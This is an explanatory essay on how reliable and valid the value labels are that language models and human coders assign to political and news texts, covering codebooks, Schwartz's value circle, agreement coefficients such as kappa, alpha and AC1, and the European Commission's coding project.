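# Reliability and validity of value labels assigned to text by language models

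## What content analysis requires of a set of labels

A value label is a code that marks a stretch of text as expressing a given value, such as security or benevolence. Social scientists have long assigned these labels by hand to speeches, news articles and party manifestos. Many researchers now use large language models, which can label far more text than any team of people could read, including social media posts and the replies of AI assistants. Researchers count the labels to compare parties, follow a debate over the years, or describe the values in an assistant's answers. The usefulness of these counts depends on the reliability and validity of the labels. Reliability is the degree to which the labels come out the same when someone repeats the coding, and validity is the degree to which they measure what the researchers say they measure.

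In November 2017 the British MP Kemi Badenoch spoke in Parliament about driverless cars. Many colleagues saw them as a threat to a hobby, she said, but they should think of people who hate driving, "a chore that eats into time better spent on other things". Pretnar Žagar, in *Agree to Disagree*, uses the remark to show how hard it is to code values. Badenoch might be defending convenience. She might as well be defending independence, since a car that drives itself frees her from having to drive it. (Her opponents could claim independence too, in their case from the machine.)

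Suppose a researcher has ten thousand such remarks, and this one is labeled "convenience". That label is defensible, but "independence" would be too, so the researcher also needs to know that another coder with the same instructions would have chosen "convenience", and that "convenience", as the coders applied it, is what the study is about.

Content analysis is the social-science method for meeting those two demands. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on it, defines its goal as "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) starts from this definition. The contexts matter because people who code a parliamentary speech usually want to learn about more than its words, such as what a party offers its voters or how a policy debate has shifted. Krippendorff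 also holds that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities, because readers bring the meaning. There is often no right answer to check a label against, so content analysts try to constrain how texts are read.

### Units, codebooks and coders

A project at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre applied this discipline to values. Between May 2023 and April 2024, 66 coders with research experience in values labelled 2,648 news articles and manifesto extracts in nine languages. *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules, and *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work went.

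Researchers must first choose the coding unit, the piece of text that receives a label. The Commission's coders highlighted strings of words within a sentence, and highlighted across sentences mainly when a very short sentence made no sense alone. Small units tie a label to particular words but remove context. Pretnar Žagar's coders saw only the sentences of a speech that mentioned AI, and they had a special code for cases where they needed to see more. A large unit, such as a whole speech or chatbot conversation, keeps the context, but it may express several values, and the label won't show which passage it is based on. Coders who mark their own passages can also agree on the value but disagree about which words express it. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared two coders' labels only where at least half of the highlighted words overlapped.

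The codebook holds the definitions of the values and the rules for applying them, and in cases like the Badenoch remark the label depends mostly on the rules. Pretnar Žagar traces the disagreements in her own experiment partly to things nobody had settled in advance. The list had 67 values, some of them near-synonyms such as compassion and empathy. Some coders labelled freely, while others preferred to write "none". It was also unclear whether to label the speaker's values or those of the people the speaker was describing.

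A codebook can settle questions like these in writing. Under the Commission's rules, when two values fit the same words, coders choose the more prominent one (a main clause usually outranks a subordinate one) and mark both only if they can't decide. The team also trained coders to prefer what the text expresses most directly over more distant goals that it might serve. Coders give each value a second code for whether the text presents it as attained or constrained, so a sentence about rising crime still counts as security, but under threat. A rule of directness would probably favour "convenience" for Badenoch, since the wasted time is explicit and independence has to be inferred. The opposite rule would be just as legitimate, as long as the codebook stated it.

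Next, coders train and do pilot coding, a trial round on a few texts to find where the rules fail. The Commission's coders practised on flashcards, each with a sentence and a few candidate values, at four levels of difficulty. They then all coded the same speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address, and discussed the results within their language groups. The discussions continued throughout the project, and the core team kept revising the guidelines as hard cases came up.

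Krippendorff would object to some of this. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he wants coders to work separately, with only identical written instructions. If they discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubts by consensus, agreement rises, but part of it then depends on understandings reached in the meetings, and a second team with only the codebook couldn't reproduce it. The Commission's team partly addressed this problem by writing its decisions into the guidelines. A rule added in the sixth month doesn't affect a text labeled in the second unless someone goes back to it, but experienced coders did review the texts where labels conflicted. Nakamura and colleagues followed the stricter approach. Their three human coders never discussed difficult cases, because the models in the study had no access to such discussions either. This probably left some disagreements that a short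 conversation would have resolved.

Working apart also means blind coding, in which each coder labels a text without seeing the label another coder gave it. Studies of language models often use label checking instead, in which a person sees the model's label and judges whether it is acceptable. A reader who sees the Badenoch remark labeled "convenience" will probably accept that label, and another who sees it labeled "independence" will probably accept that one. Both labels pass, even though two blind coders might well have disagreed. A high approval rate is evidence that the labels are defensible, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have assigned them.

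### Three kinds of reliability

Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability by the errors that each can expose.

- **Stability**: the same coder codes the same texts again and gets the same labels.
- **Reproducibility**: different coders, working independently from the same instructions, get the same labels.
- **Accuracy**: the labels match a trusted standard.

Stability is the weakest kind of reliability. A coder who marks every mention of the police as "power" will do the same next month and so appear perfectly stable. Comparing the labels with a second coder's will reveal the habit, unless the second coder shares it. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but most coding has no trusted standard to compare against, and if one existed, little coding would be needed. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore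 treat reproducibility as the strongest kind that researchers can realistically test.

A test of agreement between coders requires coders ordinary enough that another team could find similar ones, and texts that are at least roughly a random sample of the material in question. The second condition is hard to meet when coding values, because much ordinary text expresses none that a coder could identify. Scharfbillig and colleagues had their language teams pick articles that looked rich in values, so as not to waste expert time on market reports and sports results. That was a sensible use of money, but the agreement they measured on those articles may not hold for a random day's news.

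Researchers often report a language model's accuracy against reference labels, which usually come from people who didn't fully agree among themselves. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when model and human differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both readings. A comparison with one set of human labels can't distinguish these cases, so it tests reproducibility rather than accuracy, even though it treats the human labels as the standard.

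Neither of the first two kinds of evidence, however good, makes a label valid. *Scale reliability and validity* gives the example of a weighing scale that always shows ten pounds too little, which is perfectly reliable and always wrong. Similarly, a program that labels a sentence "self-direction" whenever it contains the word "freedom" will give the same results on any two computers, but it will also apply that label to "freedom from crime", where security is the better reading. Nakamura and colleagues see a tension here, because mechanical rules are easy to repeat but tend to miss the concept, while rules that leave room for judgement get closer to it but let readers differ. A usable codebook falls between the two and keeps some ambiguity.

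### From concept to score

Construct validity is the degree to which labels measure the concept they name. *Measurement Validity* (2002), by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, divides the path from concept to data into four levels, which the example of "security" helps to explain.

The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by the word, such as safe streets, defended borders, a steady job or a feeling of belonging. The second is the systematized concept, the one formulation that the researcher chooses and defines, for instance as safety and stability in the wider society. The third is the indicator, the procedure coders use to apply that definition, which here is the codebook entry with its rules and examples. The last is the score, such as the label given to one sentence or the share of a manifesto's sentences that get the label, for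 example 12%.

Adcock and Collier judge validity against the second level, the researcher's own definition. An objection that the 12% leaves out job security may be reasonable, but it concerns the definition, not the validity of the labels. The labels would be invalid if the definition did include job security and the coders kept missing it. Critics of value labels can easily confuse these two problems, because nearly everyone has their own idea of what "security" or "fairness" should cover.

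Adcock and Collier treat the claim that a score captures the concept as a hypothesis that needs evidence. The evidence can come from the content of the codebook, from other measures of the same concept, or from whether the labels relate to other variables as theory predicts.

### The Schwartz values

That last kind of evidence requires a theory, and for values the usual one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide people's lives. His original theory lists ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range into 19 values and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries.

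| Basic value | What it aims at | Values in the refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Not divided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Not divided |
| Power | Status; control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
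| Tradition | Keeping up customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. Schwartz ordered the values by whether a person can pursue two of them in one act. Defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, so those two are neighbours. It conflicts with conformity, which is across the circle from them. This order produces two broad oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence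 and universalism).

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours and has called his own division of it arbitrary. Some disagreements between coders are therefore more serious than others. Two coders who split between societal security and conformity to rules may understand the text the same way and differ only on where one value ends and the next begins. A split between security and stimulation means that something is wrong with the codebook or with one of the coders. Merging the 19 values back into ten also involves a choice. Schwartz and colleagues separated humility from questionnaire items that used to measure tradition, whereas Scharfbillig and colleagues counted it as conformity when they merged their labels.

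The choice of scheme also determines which values a text can be labelled with. "Independence" in the Badenoch remark fits easily under self-direction, but "convenience" has no obvious place on Schwartz's list, though it might loosely fit hedonism. Pretnar Žagar's team drew up its own list because Schwartz's lacked values such as privacy and trustworthiness. The main alternative is moral foundations theory, which covers moral intuitions such as care, fairness and loyalty that people typically feel when someone violates them. It suits the study of moral rhetoric, but Scharfbillig and colleagues preferred Schwartz's scheme partly because political texts also appeal to non-moral goals such as power.

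All these labels concern expressed values, which a reader can find stated or implied in a text. An operative value is a consideration that affects what a person or an AI system does, whether or not it appears in any text. The two can differ even when nobody is lying. Schwartz (2022) writes that people are rarely aware of how values affect their everyday decisions, and notice mainly when an action brings two values they cherish into conflict. Badenoch's remark expresses convenience or independence, but her vote on a bill about driverless cars might depend on something else, such as jobs or party loyalty. Inferring her vote from the label is one of the inferences from text to context in Krippendorff's definition, and it needs separate evidence.

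### When the coder is a language model

When a language model does the coding, the prompt serves as the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues built theirs from a template that covered the topic, the data, the definition of the category, the classification rules and the wording of the labels, along with an assigned role and an instruction to reason step by step. In one respect a model fits Krippendorff's conditions better than most people do, because it doesn't discuss its decisions with other coders. But he also wants any training that coders received to be describable, so that others can repeat it, and outsiders can't describe how a commercial model was trained. If the prompt gives only the word "security", the model will use a definition from that training, and the researcher won't know which one.

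Few projects can pay people to code a whole corpus twice, but a model can do it overnight. Agreement between the two runs is evidence only of stability, the weakest kind of reliability, and a model that makes the same errors every time will pass the test.

A model used as a coder can also change even if the researcher changes nothing. Companies update models without changing the product name and withdraw old versions, sometimes soon after release. Human coders also drift as they remember earlier cases and adjust, but a project leader at least knows when someone has left the team. Once a company has withdrawn a model and kept its files private, nobody can repeat the coding with the same model.

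Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Nakamura and colleagues used 13 models from six developers, but all of them were probably trained on much of the same public text. If the models share a misreading, they will agree on it, and that agreement will look like reproducibility when it is closer to one coder answering 13 times. Agreement between people can be inflated too. Krippendorff lists close acquaintance and a stake in the outcome among the causes, and the three human coders in the same study were its authors, all doctoral students at Harvard (165 crowd workers also coded texts).

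## How agreement is calculated and what the thresholds mean

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two coders made the same decision. It is easy to misread because coders who ignore the texts will still agree on some of them. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a label that fits 95% of the material. Two coders who each assign it at random to 95% of the texts will agree about 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

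Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa divides the amount by which two coders' agreement exceeds chance by the most it could exceed chance. For a yes/no label, the agreement expected by chance is the probability that both coders would say yes (one coder's rate of yes times the other's) plus the probability that both would say no.

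Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates expected disagreement by pooling all coders' decisions and finding how often two decisions drawn from the pool would differ. Both coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when coders disagree more than expected by chance.

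### Three cases with 90% agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 texts and mark those that express security. In each case below, they make the same decision on 90 texts. In case C, the first coder is a person and the second is a language model.

| Case | Both mark | Only the first marks | Only the second marks | Neither marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 |
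| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.44 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 0.62 |

In case A, each coder marks half the texts, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The coders' actual agreement exceeds chance by 0.40 out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

In case B, each coder marks only 10 texts. Chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, mostly because both coders leave most texts unmarked. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Alpha is almost the same. The 200 pooled decisions include 20 yes and 180 no, so two drawn at random would differ 18.1% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.100 / 0.181, or 0.45.

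In case C, the model labels all 10 texts that the human labeled, plus 10 more. Expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and kappa is 0.62.

Kappa puts C above B, and for someone who wants to retrieve the texts about security that is probably the right order. For someone who wants to know how common security is, the order flips. The coders in case B disagree about half of the texts they mark, but both would report a prevalence of 10%. The model in case C would report 20% where the human reports 10%, because all its disagreements go the same way. No single coefficient can carry both pieces of information, so a study needs to report its coefficient together with each coder's prevalence. (What to do about a prevalence that is off is a matter for a later section.)

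It also needs to report them for each value separately. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a coefficient calculated over all labels at once is a weighted average of the coefficients for the individual labels. With alpha's chance correction, a label's weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is its prevalence, so rare labels get little weight. If one value matches case A and another matches case B, the pooled coefficient is 0.71. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that the coders shared just half their marks on one of the two values.

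Alpha stays within 0.01 of kappa in all three cases, but they differ more when coders use a label at very different rates. Suppose the model marks 40 texts, including the human's 10. Kappa is then 0.29 and alpha 0.20. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's separate rate, which partly hides the model's over-labelling. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a disqualifying fault because a reliability measure should detect systematic differences between coders. Artstein and Poesio agree that a reliability measure should pool the coders' rates, but find that the choice usually makes little difference in practice, and even less as coders are added. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to agreement measures, mistakenly treats alpha and kappa as equivalent for two coders. Alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older relative of kappa that pools the coders' rates.

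### Where 0.80 and 0.667 come from

Researchers commonly treat 0.80 as good reliability and anything from 0.667 to 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook about practice in content analysis. Krippendorff observed that when the reliability of hand-coded data was below 0.8, correlations between two coded variables "tend to be insignificant". The threshold was a rule of thumb for researchers looking for relationships between variables, because below that level coding errors would probably hide them.

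Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers there came to apply it more rigidly. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff had called the lower boundary "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he considered even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Krippendorff also recommends a higher minimum for data used in high-stakes decisions. Medical researchers often use a much more lenient scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch based these bands only on their own judgement. On their scale, the model that doubled the prevalence of security is in "substantial" agreement with the human, but its labels are too unreliable by Krippendorff's standard to support even a tentative conclusion.

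Krippendorff's remark holds only if the disagreements are random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when they aren't. They generated 3,000 artificial cases, each with a feature and a correct label from a set of five. They then made 200 versions of the labels, corrupted to imitate a human coder, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted cases and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones (which a real study never has).

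When the errors were random, the network did well even with unreliable labels. It ignored the noise, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so the measured accuracy was too high. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, but it could happen above 0.8 when the feature predicted the label weakly.

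Their experiment concerned machine learning, but value labels can have the same problem. Suppose a model labels a text "security" whenever it mentions immigration. A researcher who compares parties will find that the party that talks most about immigration cares most about security, partly because of how the model assigns labels. Kappa could still be 0.85. The same number of random errors would instead have made the parties look more alike.

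So 0.80 is too strict for some uses and too lax for others, depending on the kind of disagreement, which the coefficient doesn't record. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the texts on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's labels still predict the other's. If they do, the disagreements follow a pattern. The test needs at least three possible labels, because when two coders disagree on a yes/no label, one's answer is always the opposite of the other's. For a yes/no label, comparing how often each coder answers yes will catch the most obvious pattern, as it does in case C.

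Other critics want to replace the cut-offs. James describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to compare a coefficient with the one obtained when the same coding task is repeated. This seems sensible for values, since nobody knows in advance how much agreement is possible on a speech about driverless cars. But it requires a second round of coding, and it can only show that a result is typical for the task. The labels for humility would still be poor if every team that coded it got 0.40.

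### The dispute over rare values

Most sentences express no value that a coder could name, and a scheme with 10 or 19 values leaves few sentences for each value. Case B is therefore closer to ordinary value coding than case A. Its coders agreed on 90 of 100 texts but scored only 0.44, which many researchers find unfair. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and a low score the kappa paradox, and it also affects alpha. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints about it have multiplied since 2013.

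The best-known alternatives keep kappa's formula but change how expected agreement is calculated. For a yes/no label, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) sets expected agreement at 0.5, regardless of how the coders label the texts. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001, sets it at 2p(1 − p) for the same label, where p is the pooled prevalence. As a label gets rarer, expected agreement rises under kappa but falls under AC1.

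Several recent studies of language models have switched from kappa to AC1. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because few of the screened papers are relevant, and *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it to compare GPT-4o's judgements of search results with human ones. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and found nearly all of it correct. On some subsets, one annotator gave the same answer every time, so kappa fell to 0.000, while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high.

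The next table gives all four coefficients for the three cases and for a case D, in which the human marks 10 texts, the model marks none, and raw agreement is again 90%.

| Case | Kappa | Alpha | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: each marks 50, 45 in common | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: each marks 10, 5 in common | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| C: human marks 10, model those and 10 more | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
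| D: human marks 10, model marks none | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

For yes/no labels, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't separate the cases. AC1 is highest for the model that never found the value. Menzner and Leidner warn that both coefficients can be positive even when coders assign a rare label at random. For example, two coders who each mark a random 10% of the texts can expect an AC1 of about 0.78.

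Artstein and Poesio defend the low coefficients. They argue that reliability is the ability to tell categories apart. When one category is very common, coders who don't discriminate at all will still agree most of the time, so the test has to be whether they agree on the rare category. They show that when a label is rare and both coders use it equally often, kappa is approximately the share of one coder's marked texts that the other also marked. In case B that share is 5 out of 10, so a kappa of 0.44 seems fair.

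Their argument also applies to an annotator who always gives the same answer. If someone approves every item, the answers don't show whether that person would have noticed a bad one. The items may all have been fine, but a score of zero is reasonable because the data contain no evidence either way. Label checking will tend to produce data like this because most labels pass.

Krippendorff has compared data without variation to the product of broken instruments or of coders who fell asleep. He was criticising data from Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, who replied in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability* (2004) that their coders had been awake. They had expected some features to be rare, had tested their codebook extensively, and were confident that the features were rare. They may well have been right, but their confidence came from knowing how they had done the work,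 and a reader can't learn that from the published coefficient.

Kappa depends on how common a value is in the texts as well as on how accurate the coders are. Suppose two coders each decide correctly on 85% of texts, whether or not the value is present, and make their errors independently. Their kappa is 0.49 if half the texts express security, but 0.26 if only a tenth do. The lower figure is unfair as a judgment of the coders, who are equally accurate in both cases, but it reflects worse labels. Out of 1,000 texts, 100 of them about security, each coder correctly marks 85 and wrongly marks 135 of the other 900, so most of the marks are errors. With 500 texts about security, 85% of the marks would be right. A researcher who plans to count the labels should care more about their quality, which kappa describes, than about the coders' skill.

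AC1 makes more sense where a "no" is a finding in itself. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers who check a list of possible defects and rightly leave nearly every box empty. They also cite Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 measures something different from kappa and so can't fix kappa's problems. Research on values mostly uses the presence of labels, which favours kappa or alpha. The safest practice is to report, for each value, how many texts were given the label by both raters, only the first, only the second, or neither, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from those four counts.

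### Several labels, loose boundaries and rating scales

The formulas so far assume one yes/no decision about a fixed piece of text. That assumption often fails in value coding, partly because a text can express several values.

One solution is to treat each value as a separate yes/no question, as in the cases above. This works well as long as nobody averages the raw agreement across values. Menzner and Leidner show why with news sentences that three annotators coded for 31 types of bias. For one sentence, one annotator chose two types and another chose three others. They had no label in common, but their raw agreement was 26 out of 31, or 84%, because both had left the other 26 types blank. Adding irrelevant types to the list would raise the figure further. Alpha calculated with pooled rates avoids this problem because it gives no weight to a label that nobody uses.

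The other solution compares the whole sets of labels and gives partial credit for overlap. Suppose one coder labels a text with security alone and another with security, tradition and conformity. The Jaccard distance is one minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels used, here 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The Dice distance, which counts the shared label twice, is 0.50. A third distance, proposed by the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau, is 1/3 whenever one set contains the other. Alpha can be calculated with any of these distances, but the result differs for each, which Artstein and Poesio see as a serious obstacle to interpreting it. Researchers have to choose the distance before the calculation, because they learn nothing about the coders if they try all three and report the best result.

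When coders highlight their own passages, they may also disagree about where a passage begins and ends. A coefficient that requires exact matches counts even a small difference in the highlighted words as a full disagreement. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a 50-utterance text that two coders each divide into two segments, placing their boundaries one utterance apart. The coders agree on 96% of the boundary decisions, but the coefficient is only 0.65.

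Krippendorff's version of alpha for highlighted passages measures disagreement by length. Where two passages overlap, the disagreement is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts that only one coder highlighted. If one coder highlights words 1 to 10 and the other highlights words 4 to 12, those parts are three and two words long, which gives 9 + 4 = 13. If the second coder had highlighted nothing there, the disagreement would be 10 squared, or 100. A missed passage therefore counts much more than a small difference in where a passage starts or ends. Krippendorff also separates agreement on which passages should be coded from agreement on which code they get. The figures for the European Commission's coders are of the second kind, because the team compared labels only where at least half of the highlighted words overlapped. This excludes passages that only one coder highlighted.

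Some studies ask for a rating instead of a label, for example how strongly a text expresses benevolence from 0 to 3. A disagreement of one point should then count less than a disagreement of three. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with five people who rated how 40 newspaper articles presented a political challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 when the ratings are treated as unrelated categories, but rises to 0.76 when they are treated as ranks, because most disagreements were between adjacent ratings. Correlation would be the wrong statistic for measuring agreement, because a model that always rates one point above the human correlates perfectly with the human without ever giving the same rating.

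### Distances on the circle of values

Schwartz's circle suggests a similar refinement for value labels, since confusing neighbouring values is a smaller mistake than confusing opposite ones. Krippendorff supplies a distance for categories that lie on a circle at equal intervals. For ten values it is

distance = sin²(180° × steps apart / 10)

where the steps go the short way round. The table gives the cost of each confusion for a text that one coder labels self-direction.

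| The other coder's label | Steps apart | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hedonism | 2 | 0.35 |
| Achievement | 3 | 0.65 |
| Power | 4 | 0.90 |
| Security | 5 | 1.00 |

Alpha can depend heavily on the choice of distance. Suppose two coders each assign one value to each of 100 texts, use all ten values equally often, and agree on 60 texts. If every disagreement has a distance of 1, alpha is 0.56. With the circular distance, alpha is 0.92 if all 40 disagreements are between neighbouring values and 0.20 if they are all between opposite values.

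The 0.92 would be a good sign for a study of whether a party's language leans towards openness or conservation. But power and security are also adjacent, and they belong to different broad groups, self-enhancement and conservation. A model that repeatedly labelled security as power would be penalised only 0.10 each time, even though its errors would shift the balance between the groups. The customary cut-offs don't help to interpret this figure, because Krippendorff's remark about 0.8 didn't concern circular distances based on a theory of values.

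The circle is also not evenly spaced. Schwartz's original diagram places tradition and conformity in the same wedge, one outside the other, and the gaps between the other values vary in survey data. Assuming even spacing also makes the penalty for confusing two values depend on how finely the theory divides the circle. Stimulation and achievement are undivided and two steps apart in both the ten-value and 19-value versions, but the penalty for confusing them falls from 0.35 to 0.11 only because Schwartz and colleagues divided other values.

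Researchers can replace the even spacing with distances estimated from survey data, and software such as the R package *krippendorffsalpha* accepts user-defined distances. But those distances would describe how the values relate in people's questionnaire answers, and coders may confuse values for other reasons, such as similar wording in the codebook. It seems best to report the ordinary alpha first, then the weighted one, with a list of the most frequent confusions.

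### Confidence intervals and the size of the sample

All these coefficients are estimates from a sample of texts that more than one coder has labelled. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.68 to 0.92 in case A and from about 0.16 to 0.73 in case B. In case B, where each coder finds the value in ten of 100 texts, the interval is too wide for the researcher to tell poor coding from fairly good coding. Ten times as many texts in the same proportions would narrow it to roughly 0.35 to 0.54.

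Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the existing data and recalculating alpha for each. In the newspaper example, 10,000 samples gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the estimate of 0.76. They also calculated the chance that the true alpha is below a required minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for 0.80. These probabilities are more useful than a test of whether agreement beats chance, because nearly any coding passes that test. Their method resamples pairs of ratings, but pairs from the same article aren't independent, so resampling whole articles would probably give a wider interval.

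According to AgreeStat, a site that promotes AC1, the standard error of kappa stays above 0.3 for some patterns of ratings, however many texts the coders read. These are presumably patterns in which hardly any texts are labeled with the value. Precision depends on the number of such texts, and a large sample may contain very few.

Krippendorff's rule for sample size, as Artstein and Poesio report it, is that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. If two coders each assign a category to half the texts, they will both assign it to about one text in four by chance, so 20 texts are enough. If they each assign it to 10% of the texts, they need 500, and at 2% they need 12,500. A model can easily label 12,500 texts, but people must be paid to code them independently.

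Researchers usually address this by selecting texts that are likely to contain the value, for instance by keyword or by a first pass with the model. This gives the coders more cases on which they could disagree, but it also raises the value's prevalence in the sample, which raises the coefficient, as it did for the two coders who were right 85% of the time. Researchers who sample this way therefore have to weight the texts back to their real proportions before reporting a coefficient for the corpus. Using the model for the first pass adds another risk, because the texts in which it missed the value are the least likely to reach the human coders.

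## How far human coders agree about values

The European Commission's project gave its coders an unusual amount of support. After the initial training, the leaders of the nine language groups met the core team every week to decide hard cases, and the coders held their own meetings every two weeks, as Scharfbillig and colleagues describe. After about four months, the team measured agreement to see where the coders needed more training.

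Alpha was only 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for the 19 refined ones before anyone settled the disagreements. Both figures are below 0.667, the customary minimum even for tentative conclusions. Agreement varied widely between language groups.

| Language | Coders | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
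| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

All nine groups used the same guide, but each coded different texts, so it's hard to say why the Greek coders agreed with each other so much more than the German coders did. Team size doesn't fully explain it, since the Dutch group was the smallest and had one of the lowest alphas. The Greek coders may have understood the guide better. They may also have developed shared habits in their meetings, and Krippendorff distrusts agreement that comes from such habits. A second Greek team with only the written guide would show which explanation is right.

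The weekly rulings don't seem to have raised agreement. Alpha stayed fairly stable within each group throughout the campaign, even as the guide kept growing, though it might have fallen without the rulings. Merging the 19 values into ten raised alpha by only 0.06, so confusion between two parts of the same basic value, such as personal and societal security, accounted for only a small part of the disagreement.

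In one case, two coders disagreed about an article on a shortage of American school bus drivers. A federal waiver would let states drop a test on engine parts and concentrate on tests "critical to safety", which would put more qualified drivers on the road. One coder highlighted the words about getting children to school and chose universalism, in the sense of concern for everyone's welfare. The other also highlighted the words about safety tests and chose societal security. Both labels are reasonable, and the choice may have depended on where each coder started highlighting.

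The team drew 32,500 random news articles for each of the seven EU languages and narrowed them by topic to about 600. The group leaders then chose up to 300 that seemed to express many values. The final collection has 2,354 articles from all nine languages, plus 294 extracts from the manifestos of 70 parties. Societal security was the most common value, while tradition and hedonism were among the rarest. That ranking partly reflects the choice of topics, which included defence, immigration and the economy but not sport or the arts, so it can't be taken as a ranking for the news in general.

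### Co-occurrence and party profiles

Scharfbillig and colleagues also checked whether the final labels fit Schwartz's theory. They calculated how often two values appeared in the same sentence, relative to how common each was. A ratio above 1 means the presence of one value makes the other more likely. Neighbouring values on the circle should have high ratios and opposing ones low ratios.

Some pairs of values fit the circle. The ratio was 1.42 for hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbours, and 0.27 for conformity and stimulation, which conflict. Tradition and hedonism had the highest ratio, 2.41, which the team attributes to passages about festivals and national celebrations. The team's conclusion that the pattern broadly matches the circle seems to overstate the match, because tradition and conformity, which share a wedge of the circle, had a ratio of only 0.33, while tradition and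 self-direction, on opposite sides, had a ratio of 0.73.

The poor match with the circle is probably due to the rule that coders should choose the more prominent of two values. Neighbouring values are the most likely to fit the same words, so the rule removes much of the co-occurrence that the check measures. The poor match is therefore only weak evidence against the labels.

The other check compared party manifestos from seven countries. Liberal parties scored highest on self-direction and achievement, conservative parties on tradition, green parties on nature, and nationalist and radical right parties on power and conformity. This is roughly what a political scientist would expect, though the nationalist parties' top scores on humility and caring fit less well. But the scores came from a model trained on the human labels, so they test the coders' work only indirectly. Some of the matches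 are also easy to get, since almost any method would give a high nature score to a party that writes about forests.

The profiles show why moderate agreement between coders needn't ruin a study if their errors are random. Such errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of sentences.

### Ratings by the general public

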